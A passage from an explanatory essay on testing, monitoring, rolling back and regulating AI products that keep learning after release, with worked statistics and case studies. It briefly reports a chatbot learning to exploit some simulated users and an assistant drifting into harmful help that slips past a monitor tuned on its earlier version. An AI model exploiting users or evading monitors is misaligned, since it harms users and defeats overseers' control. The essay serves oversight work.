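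Chan suggests *metamorphic testing* as one method that might still work on a product that keeps changing. Testers change something that shouldn't affect the product's answer, then check that the answer stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Testers therefore don't need an up-to-date list of right answers. But a car that breaks the law equally at noon and at midnight would pass, and Chan doubts that the method would be enough alone.

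### Testing histories instead of one version

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study *trajectories*, the paths along which a system's behaviour can move as people use it. After each turn, an update rule *U* turns the system's state *z*, everything it carries forward, into the next state:

*z*ₙₑₓₜ = *U*(*z*, *x*, *y*, *r*)

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output, and *r* is any feedback. For a chatbot with memory, *U* may add or rewrite a note, while for a product like Composer, *U* adjusts the parameters. The output can also influence the next input, because users react to what they read.

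The system's state may include billions of parameters, too many for anyone to interpret one by one. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it as a *behavioural profile*: what the system can do and what it tends to do. Psychologists similarly describe people by a few traits rather than by everything that has happened to them. But the profile leaves out some relevant information. Two assistants may have the same skills and habits, but if only one has a customer's password in its memory, only that one can reveal it.

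To find out where trajectories could lead, evaluators would build a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which many copies of a system learn from different histories. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own review of its work. At intervals, evaluators would pause the learning and test each copy. The pause also prevents the copy from learning from the test questions, which answers part of Chan's objection.

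Evaluators might test a customer-service agent by running 1,000 copies in a sandbox for 200 rounds each, with simulated customers who are patient, angry or dishonest. A test that stopped after 40 rounds would have missed the collapse that Shao and colleagues saw begin after about 50. If all 1,000 copies stayed safe, evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such runs would go wrong. A product with 10 million users could still go wrong for about 30,000 of them. The calculation also holds only if the simulated customers behave like real ones.

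Evaluators could then use the sandbox records to train a *predictive monitor*. Each record would link a state and the interactions that followed it to the behaviour evaluators then measured. Once the agent is in use, the monitor might forecast, for example, a 20% chance that more than 5% of its refunds will be unjustified within the next 50 rounds. The company could then step in before customers or staff noticed a problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want the monitor to flag when a trajectory is becoming hard to predict or looks like the work of an attacker. They cite one early example, which forecasts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation. For learning that lasts beyond the session, they propose the method but report no experimental results.

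### Why the forecasts might fail

Forecasting assumes that similar states lead to similar behaviour. In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences instead grow exponentially, which is why nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day months ahead. Suppose the gap between two nearly identical assistants doubles every week:

gap after *t* weeks = initial gap × 2ᵗ

If the monitor measures an assistant's state to within a thousandth of the full range, and the error doubles every week, its forecast becomes useless after about ten weeks, because the error has by then grown 1,024-fold (2¹⁰). Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely would gain only another ten weeks. Randomness in the system's answers doesn't remove the problem.

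Pacchiardi and colleagues consider chaos plausible in learning products but don't show that it occurs. Cao and colleagues' repeated training runs differed greatly, which shows considerable sensitivity, but the runs were too short to show whether the differences would have kept growing.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and then rarely leaves. A ball rolling downhill ends up in one valley or another depending on where it starts. Similarly, a chatbot's existing notes affect which notes it retrieves and what it writes next, so an early remark might start a pattern that later use reinforces. If every history in the sandbox leads to the same attractor, evaluators learn nothing about the others, which an attacker can search for.

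Testers can prove that a system is sensitive by finding one pair of histories that diverge, and that it has a bad attractor by finding one bad outcome, but no number of good runs can rule out either problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to build products that are easier to forecast. One option is a *contractive* update rule, which shrinks the difference between two states whenever both have the same experience. Retraining worked this way in the example with cooking videos. However, a contractive rule also makes the effects of old experience fade. This may suit software that picks thumbnails, but users expect an assistant to remember an allergy.

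### Do existing methods suffice?

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that their proposal is needed even though companies already have output filters. They agree that filters will still catch things like abusive language, but they expect learning products to develop abilities that a filter misses or detects too late.

Evaluators arguably already explore what a model could become when they attack and retrain it before release. Much of the sandbox work would be the same, continued for longer, so it is only partly convincing to reply that the existing exercises ignore what happens to a particular system once it is in use. The forecasts are more original than the sandbox work.

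Developers of narrow products can test after every learning step, as researchers do with systems that learn a few well-defined tasks. A company can automatically check a pricing rule or a set of thumbnail counts after each update, so it probably doesn't need to forecast how they will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing after every step is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user, and they are right about chatbots.

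The most pessimistic view is that no general-purpose system that learns can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be right, and say only experiments on today's systems can settle it. If it is right, monitors could predict how such products will behave only a short time ahead, and companies would have a strong reason to restrict how much the products learn.

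### Monitors that go out of date

Companies also monitor their products after release, but they usually tune the monitors on the version they tested, so the monitors can become less accurate as the product changes. Suppose a monitor gives each answer from a coding assistant a risk score and blocks those above 70. At release, nearly all harmful answers score above 70 and nearly all harmless ones score below. After months of work with a security team, the assistant writes harmless explanations of software flaws that score 80, so the monitor blocks them. It has also begun to give harmful help in a style that the monitor's designers never saw, and those answers score 50 and get through.

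Pacchiardi and colleagues make the same point about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They warn that the failures are correlated because the release tests and the monitor depend on the same assumption, so a change that makes the tests outdated may also disable the monitor.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that developers will one day check a model's internal mechanisms after every batch of updates. This could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, and it might take fewer resources than testing thousands of prompts. But current methods for finding such mechanisms assume a fixed model. A developer could also easily check the wrong mechanism. In models whose refusals had weakened, Cao and colleagues' probe still worked when applied at the end of the user's request, so a developer who looked only there would have found nothing wrong.

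### When users can't tell what changed

Regular users also test a product informally. A doctor learns over months which of the software's warnings deserve attention, and that knowledge goes out of date when the software changes. Hatherley calls part of this problem *update opacity*, which occurs when even expert users can't tell why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Explaining the new output isn't enough to solve it, because a doctor might understand why the software now recommends surgery and still not know why it recommended drugs before the update.

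Hatherley argues that a change in a learning system is more worrying than a change in a human expert's mind, because people can explain why their advice has changed, small additions to their knowledge seldom alter their judgment drastically, and each expert affects fewer decisions. The first reason is weaker for chatbots, which can answer questions about their own advice. But a chatbot's explanation of the change is a guess unless the system has kept a record of what the earlier version did.

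Developers could try to preserve what users have learned. The *compatibility score* of an update is

*C* = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85. If the new version gets 76 of the original 80 right, *C* is 76/80, or 95%. If it gets only 70 of them right, along with 15 of the other 20, its accuracy is still 85%, but *C* falls to 70/80, or 87.5%. It now makes ten mistakes in cases where users had good reason to trust it, because the old version got them right.

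*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports an experiment with this kind of change. Online workers did a task with an AI adviser for 150 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the adviser, which was right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time. Compatible updates improved the joint performance of worker and AI, but incompatible ones made it worse, even though the new adviser was more accurate. Performance settled again once workers had adjusted, but a product that changes every few hours may not give its users time to adjust.

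Hatherley notes that requiring compatibility tends to limit how much an update can improve the system. For a condition such as sepsis, which has no agreed definition or test, developers may also be unable to tell which cases each version got right.

### Do people notice when a tool gets worse?

Experiments suggest that people often keep relying on an unhelpful assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 128 students talked to an assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. Without feedback after each conversation, they didn't learn to rely less on the unhelpful one. In all three groups, the assistant moved students' confidence towards its own position by 43 to 46 percentage points. In an earlier experiment that did give feedback, how much people relied on the assistant came to depend on its record. A programmer gets such feedback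 whenever code fails to run, but someone who asks about a friendship may never find out whether the advice was good.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied people who had helped cause the change. The 280 participants corrected a software agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a simple game. After each of five rounds, the agent switched to a new policy that fitted their corrections. The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse. One group got only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

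People's ability to recognize the better policy depended heavily on which demonstration they saw. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42% of the time. People who saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most chose it 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their demonstrations, so a company that judged its update notices by user satisfaction could easily choose the less informative kind. Solomon and colleagues could find the more revealing board because they knew the exact scoring rule, and nobody has such a rule for a chatbot.

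A change can also matter to people for reasons other than accuracy. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined Reddit communities of people with AI companions and found that a third of the discussions concerned reactions to model changes or ways of coping with them. The changes were mostly updates by the makers, and users generally saw them as something a company had done to their companion, not something the companion had chosen. If a companion instead changed through learning, its user might find it much harder to know whom to blame, or whether it had changed at all.

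### Which changes should users hear about?

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) treats the problem as one of access to information about what changed. Sometimes nobody has recorded the change, or the record is buried in technical documents, or the user has no time to read it or can't understand it.

If the company told users about every change, a checkpoint every five hours would mean nearly five notices a day, and users would soon stop reading them, even the important ones. If it said nothing, users would rely on experience that no longer applied. Stopping all updates wouldn't work either, because patients and equipment would still change.

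Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold. The provider regularly measures a set of properties that matter for safe use, such as accuracy and stability, and tells users about an update if

Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > ε

Here *m*(*t*₀) is the set of measurements at release, *m*(*tᵢ*) is the set after update *i*, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. The rule applies to changes that regulators already permit but that could still mislead someone who knows the product's older behaviour.

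Their main example is software that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait. After eight months, new firmware in the hospitals' scanners alters the data, and the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often than before.

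With made-up figures, and Δ as the sum of the differences, the rule might work like this:

| Measurement | At release | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| False alarms | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| Patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 30% | 42% | 12 points |

The total is 14 points, so a threshold of 10 would trigger a notice. Without the last row, the total would be 2, and the doctors would get no notice. Like tests before release, the rule works only if someone has thought to measure the property that changes.

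Comparing each update with the release version catches gradual drift. Ten updates that each moved the measurements 2 points in the same direction would add up to a 20-point change, although no single update would look important. But once the product passes the threshold, every later update triggers another notice unless the product moves back within it. The provider could reset the baseline after each notice, but a doctor returning from six months' leave would still remember the older version.

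The form of the notice should depend on who needs it. For doctors, Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a banner in the software itself, such as "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Tapping it would open a short comparison, while auditors would get a full record. They haven't tested this design, and a banner may not be enough. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a small trial of software that tracks users' trust in an AI tool, participants didn't revise their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when the tool got worse, and a fixed on-screen warning had almost no effect. The researchers chose when to step in instead of doing so at random, so the trial can't reliably show which kinds of prompt work. Still, together with the results from Solomon and colleagues, it suggests that the software should show doctors the comparison without requiring a tap, and use the cases on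 which the old and new versions disagree most.

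## How can a developer check, limit and undo updates?

A notice about an update leaves users to cope with the change, but the developer can also keep a bad update from reaching them or undo it afterwards. Suppose an online shop's customer-service assistant retrains every week on customers' ratings, and version 31 has just finished training. A careful company would record what changed, rerun its tests, release the new version to a few customers, watch for side effects, and widen the release in stages. It would also keep version 30 ready to restore if something went wrong.

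### From training to release

Besides the new parameters, the record should include the data that version 31 learned from, the reward, the assistant's standing instructions, the filter settings and the test results. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a change to a threshold, a data-processing step or the interface can alter what users get, or how they should interpret it, even when the model stays the same. Without a record, nobody can work out which change caused a problem, although the record can't show whether an update is good.

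In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's engineers made these changes, but a product with a learning loop could make many more updates and cause the same confusion.

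The developer can next run *regression tests*, a fixed set of cases that earlier versions handled well. For example, the shop might check that the assistant still refuses to reveal another customer's address. Cursor runs regression tests on each Composer checkpoint because they catch the return of known faults, though they miss faults that no one thought to write a case for.

The 26 March change to Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, and Claude seemed forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it.

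The 16 April change added an instruction to the model to keep its answers short. It passed several weeks of testing. When engineers later removed the model's instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic could therefore have detected the fault before release, but only with tests it hadn't run.

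The shop could now give version 31 to 1% of customers while the rest keep version 30. Engineers call the first group a *canary*. Its use of the update can reveal problems that didn't appear in testing. The team compares the two groups on *guardrail metrics*, measures that the update isn't meant to improve but must not make worse. For the assistant, these might be refunds per thousand conversations, complaints, and requests to speak to a person. The team should decide in advance what result would stop the release, because people who have just seen excellent ratings can easily excuse a rise in refunds.

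Developers who use guardrail metrics still have to decide how much loss is acceptable. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default so that it would respond faster. Internal tests had correctly shown slightly lower quality and much shorter delays, and the engineers thought the trade-off was worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

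Canary releases can also miss a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that began sending 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of normal answers and 10% of faulty ones. The overall rate would rise only from 5% to 5.04%. A company would need about 4.7 million rated answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

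A routine change to how the company spread its traffic then made the bug much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. With the same made-up ratings, about 12,500 answers in each group would now be enough. The average also hid how unevenly the bug affected people, because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. Engineers had trouble finding the cause partly because privacy rules limited their access to conversations. Those rules are worth having, but they make the company depend more on users who choose to report problems.

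Some harms appear only after a canary release has ended. For example, a customer may dispute a payment two months after the assistant misled her. Companies therefore widen a release in steps, say from 1% to 10% to 50%, and wait at each step for a *soak period*. Anthropic has promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make its model less capable.

Waiting to release an update to all users conflicts with fast learning. If Cursor had tried each Composer checkpoint on a small group for 24 hours, most of the new data would have come from users of an older model, which makes training less reliable. A company can train often and release rarely, but then it loses part of the benefit of learning from live use.

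### Why a series of approved updates can still do harm

Even a good test becomes less protective when a company uses it repeatedly. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates. If the company submits 20 harmful updates and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

At one update every five hours, 20 updates take just over four days. The company could keep the total chance of error across all 20 below 5% by allowing each test only a 0.25% chance. But each test would then need roughly twice as much data to pass good updates as often as before.

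The other problem can arise even when every test result is correct. No test can prove that two versions are equal, so companies often accept a new version if it is at most slightly worse than the old one. If each of 20 updates is half a point less accurate than the last, the product loses ten points of accuracy but passes every test. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. It can happen when each trial compares a new drug with the most recently approved one, and each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse.

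In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated how different approval rules would affect diagnostic software. They measured *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and was no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

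In the first simulation, the manufacturer proposed updates for 200 rounds. Each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the second, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the manufacturer retrained the software on a growing set of data, so its updates were mostly good.

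| Approval rule | Sensitivity at the end, small losses | Sensitivity at the end, declines and improvements | Average sensitivity, growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

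Comparing each update only with the latest approved version led to bio-creep. The software lost about seven points of sensitivity, and a similar amount of specificity, over roughly nine approved updates. Comparing each update with the first version prevented this, because the standard stayed the same. But once the software had become much better than the first version, it could lose most of that improvement and still pass the comparison.

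The last rule in the table avoids both problems. A new version must pass against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. The rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds to 0.2. Each new set of tests uses part of this allowance until it leaves the window. Spread evenly, the allowance gives each update about a 1.3% chance of error. With an unlimited window, the company would eventually use up the allowance and be unable to approve even good updates.

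The last column shows that, when updates were mostly good, approving everything gave an average sensitivity nearly ten points higher than the more cautious budgeted rule did. The difference came from delay, since both ended at about 95%. Feng and colleagues also tried a version of the rule that enlarges the budget whenever an update proves clearly better than its predecessors. This helped slightly when the software improved in large steps.

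The budgeted rule showed a more serious weakness when conditions changed. In another simulation, the proposed updates were worse on average but sometimes looked better for a while. The rule approved some of them at the wrong moment, and sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for software that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that guarantees of this kind hold only if the data distribution stays the same. A learning loop rarely meets that condition, since users change and the product may be changing them. Feng and colleagues suggest letting an automatic rule approve updates for a couple of years at a time, with a thorough expert review in between. A product that updates every few hours would need much more frequent reviews.

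### Detecting drift after release

Once all customers have version 31, the shop has no group on version 30 to compare them with. It can instead track a measure over time. The *CUSUM* rule, short for cumulative sum, adds up small shortfalls until they are too large to be chance. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. For detecting a fall, the rule is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + (μ − mᵢ) − k)

Here *mᵢ* is the latest measurement and μ is its normal average. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the rule raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) sets *h* at four standard deviations.

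Suppose staff check a sample of the assistant's answers every week. Normally 90% are correct, with a standard deviation of one point, so *h* is 4. The shop sets *k* at 0.5.

| Week | Correct answers | Shortfall minus 0.5 | Running total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 89.2% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 90.4% | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 88.6% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 88.9% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 88.3% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
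| 7 | 89.0% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 88.4% | 1.1 | 4.3 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming, since the worst is only 1.7 points below normal. Setting *h* to 3 would have triggered the alarm a week earlier. But if the weekly figures vary independently and follow a bell curve, that setting would also trigger a false alarm about every 120 weeks on average, instead of every 340.

An overall average can hide a decline that affects only some people. Kundu and colleagues simulated this with mammograms by changing the mix of patients in later batches, and found that CUSUM quickly detected the resulting drops in performance. A company can run a separate chart for each group of users, but more charts produce more false alarms. With 20 independent charts like the one above, the shop would get a false alarm about every 17 weeks.

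For a product that keeps learning, someone also has to decide what counts as normal. If the shop resets μ to the latest average after every update, gradual decline will never trigger an alarm, for the same reason that comparing only with the latest version allows bio-creep. If the shop keeps the original μ, it won't notice if the assistant improves and then loses that improvement. The shop could run a separate chart against each baseline.

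CUSUM requires data on which answers were right, and those data may take time to arrive. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated mental-health classifier handled 300 cases a day, and an alarm was meant to go off when precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell by more than 5% from its starting level. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm came soon after the decline began. When outcomes arrived a week late, the alarm was late by several rounds of 500 cases. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, the alarm never came during the simulation.

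Companies can look for warning signs without knowing outcomes, but these signs are less reliable. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring practice, notes that comparing incoming data with earlier data can flag changes that don't affect performance. If the shop starts selling garden furniture, customers will ask new questions, but the assistant may still answer them well.

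A developer can also estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model is 90% sure of its answers on average, the monitor reports 90% accuracy. This works as long as the confidence is justified. If the shop then changes its returns policy and the assistant keeps giving the old answer with the same confidence, real accuracy may drop to 80% while the monitor still reports 90%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates tend to be too optimistic when the relationship between the data and the right answer changes.

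Monitoring gets harder still when people act on the product's predictions. Suppose hospital software predicts that 50 of 100 patients will develop septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors give all 100 the extra treatment, and only 15 develop septic shock. The outcomes alone can't show whether the software was right and the treatment prevented 35 cases, or the software overestimated the risk.

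Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose a version of CUSUM that uses only untreated patients and compares those with similar predicted risks. The method is valid if doctors' choices among such patients don't depend on signs missing from the records, or if any bias in those choices stays constant. It detects errors slowly when doctors trust the software too much. If they treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, hardly any high-risk patients remain untreated, and an error that mainly affects that group may go unnoticed for a long time. They also mention randomly withholding the software's advice in some cases, where this is ethical, to get cleaner evidence.

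Retraining can also delay or prevent alarms. In the paper's simulations, it delayed the median alarm after a large shift by 80 observations. After a small shift, fewer than half of the runs gave an alarm, often because retraining had already repaired the model. On real hospital records, a locked calculator for the risk of nausea after surgery set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the risk estimates of a continually retrained version stayed accurate. A missing alarm can therefore mean that retraining has kept the model accurate. To check whether it has, a company must keep the cases it uses for monitoring out of the training data, since a model will look better than it is on cases it has learned from.

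### Restoring, deleting and unlearning

Restoring a checkpoint is the simplest way to undo a learned change, but it takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. The old version also has to work with everything that has changed around it. If version 30 was built for customers' notes in a format that the shop has since replaced, it could fail when the shop needs it, so engineers should practise the switch in advance.

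Undoing only part of a change can cause unexpected problems. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a fault that occasionally made the model drop its most likely next word. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that it had been hiding. In September they rolled back the new code one model at a time.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the faulty version did while it was in use. The shop has already paid the refunds, and version 30 can still read the notes that version 31 wrote to customers' memories. If each note is labelled with its date and the version that wrote it, the shop can find and delete the suspect ones. It also has to find any summaries the system has since made from them. After deleting a note, engineers can check that the deletion worked by asking the assistant something it could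 answer only from that note.

Removing the influence of particular data from a model's parameters, which researchers call *machine unlearning*, is much harder. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never seen the data. Retraining from scratch without the data is the certain way to achieve this, but for a large model it is usually too expensive to do for every removal request.

One method reduces retraining by dividing the training data among, say, 20 separate models and combining their answers. To remove one customer's data, the company retrains only the model that used them, which takes about a twentieth of the work. The benefit shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 customers ask for deletion and their data are spread at random, about 13 of the 20 models will need retraining. Each model also learns from less data, which can make it less accurate. The method doesn't suit a product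 built on one large language model.

Approximate methods instead adjust the existing parameters. A typical one runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, making the model less likely to produce it, while continuing normal training on other text so that the model doesn't lose useful skills. This takes much less computation, but the information may still be in the model and only be harder to reach. In experiments from 2024, language models treated with these methods retained an average of 21% of the text they were supposed to forget. After engineers compressed the same models, a routine step that stores each parameter less precisely, the figure was 83%. A company that uses approximate methods therefore shouldn't promise a customer that her data no longer influence the model.

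In a learning loop, even full retraining can't remove every effect of a bad batch of ratings. The shop can restore the checkpoint from before the batch and train again on the later data, but the contaminated versions helped to produce those data. Without the bad batch, the next version would have given different answers, and nobody has the ratings customers would have given them.

It is therefore often better to keep what the product learns from each business customer separate from the start. A company can store it in a small set of added parameters for each customer and delete that set when the customer leaves. This works only if the same data haven't also been used to train the shared model.

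### How far should the product be allowed to move?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's suggestion of keeping a model close to the version that evaluators tested requires a way to measure distance. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

π₀(a) is the probability that the tested version takes action *a*, and π(a) is the probability that the new version does. The sum covers all possible actions, and it is zero if the two versions behave identically. Training then increases the reward while keeping the divergence below a cap.

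Suppose the tested assistant offers a refund for 10% of complaints and an explanation for the rest. A cap of 0.1 lets the refund rate rise to at most about 26%, however well customers rate refunds. The cap also limits good changes. If the shop sells a batch of broken kettles and refunds become right for 60% of complaints, the assistant still can't go above about 26%. Reaching 60% would require a cap of about 0.75, which would also allow much larger harmful changes.

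A cap on average divergence can also miss a drastic change in a small share of cases. If the assistant began offering refunds for every complaint from the 2% of customers who shout the most, but otherwise behaved as before, the average divergence would be only about 0.05. The chatbot that learned to exploit 2% of its simulated users might have passed such a limit. A company would need separate caps for different groups and situations, so someone would again have to guess where problems might appear.

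To prevent gradual drift, the reference version should stay fixed until testers have fully examined a new one. A fixed reference holds back improvement most when the product still has much to learn. In Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulation with growing data, refusing all updates left sensitivity at 57%, while the updated software reached about 95%. That gap is unusually large because the first version had learned from only 20 cases. A mature product would probably lose much less from a tight cap on changes, at least until its users' needs changed.

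### Who can stop a release?

All of these checks depend on someone having the authority to act on a bad result. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee model launches with the full board, and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and that its responsibilities included the risk of a poorly designed chatbot harming people's mental health.

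OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) strengthens this arrangement by requiring the board of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had criticised the company's plans, concluded that the nonprofit overseeing the company can halt the release of a model.

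These powers suit large, infrequent decisions. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and its four members couldn't examine a new checkpoint every five hours. For frequent updates, the engineer on duty needs the authority to restore the previous version at once, without first persuading a manager whose targets depend on the launch. A mistaken rollback loses a few hours of improvement, which is usually minor compared with the harm of leaving a harmful version in use.

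By contrast, Meta has moved many routine decisions towards the teams that build the products. Citing internal documents, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists risks and requirements. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People can still review a project, but no longer do so by default.

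Meta disputes part of this account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said the system applies rules people have written in advance and sends the issues it flags to human reviewers. The company also told Allyn and Bond that it automated only low-risk decisions and audited them. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). According to Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, AI was a core part of the review programme by March 2026, filling in documents and looking for problems throughout development.

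Automation makes sense for checks that a rule can express, such as whether a new feature deletes data on time, because people forget such checks and software applies them consistently. The weak point is deciding which updates a person should review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. A questionnaire also works poorly for a learned update, because the team must report what has changed and may not know after a round of learning.

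Having people review every update wouldn't necessarily solve this. With a checkpoint every five hours and four hours of review for each, four full-time staff could cover them all, though every update would reach users four hours later. Keeping those reviewers attentive would be harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that people who supervise AI agents approve so many requests that they stop looking closely, tend to accept what the system suggests, and gradually lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. The same could well happen to reviewers who see hundreds of harmless updates in a row, although the paper didn't study them.

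AI can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic later gave its code-review tool the faulty Claude Code change along with the relevant code. The tool found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with the older Opus 4.6. People could then concentrate on updates that move a guardrail metric, use a new kind of data or change the reward. A company could test its human and AI reviewers by occasionally submitting a version with a known fault. If they approved three out of ten such versions, the company would know to release less often or give each review more time.

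## How do regulators approve a product that will change after approval?

Most companies decide for themselves how carefully to check a learned update, but a company that sells software for diagnosing patients also needs a regulator's permission. If the regulator approves only the version it examined, the company must apply again for every important change. Approving whatever the software later becomes would avoid this, but patients would then learn very little from the examination. US medical device law and the EU's AI Act instead let a company describe certain changes in advance and then make them without applying again.

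The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class and reach the market through *510(k)* clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the *De Novo* route, and the riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, which requires clinical evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that under this system the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new application. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) notes that approval has taken more than a year for some AI devices, which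 makes repeated applications a serious burden.

### From a proposal to a statute

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed reviewing planned changes together with the device. The proposal had two elements: "pre-specifications", which describe what the manufacturer intends to change, and an "algorithm change protocol", which describes how it will do so safely (Mulero, *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*, 2019). The FDA acknowledged that this approach might need new legislation (Covington, *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software*, 2019).

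Under the legislation Congress passed in December 2022, a manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change that follows a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) the FDA has already approved. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change", so a manufacturer can't get a device that falls short of that standard approved by promising that it will improve.

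The statute also requires a company seeking 510(k) clearance to compare its device with the version that the FDA originally authorised, not with one that the manufacturer has since changed under a plan. Otherwise small losses could build up from one company's device to the next, much as in bio-creep. But if the changed version later gets its own clearance, other companies may use it for comparison.

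The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gave detailed advice. The current version (2025) keeps the same title, three parts and routes to approval, and National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates it to 18 August 2025. The recommendations don't bind manufacturers, and having a plan is optional, as officials stressed in the FDA's industry webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

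### What goes into a plan

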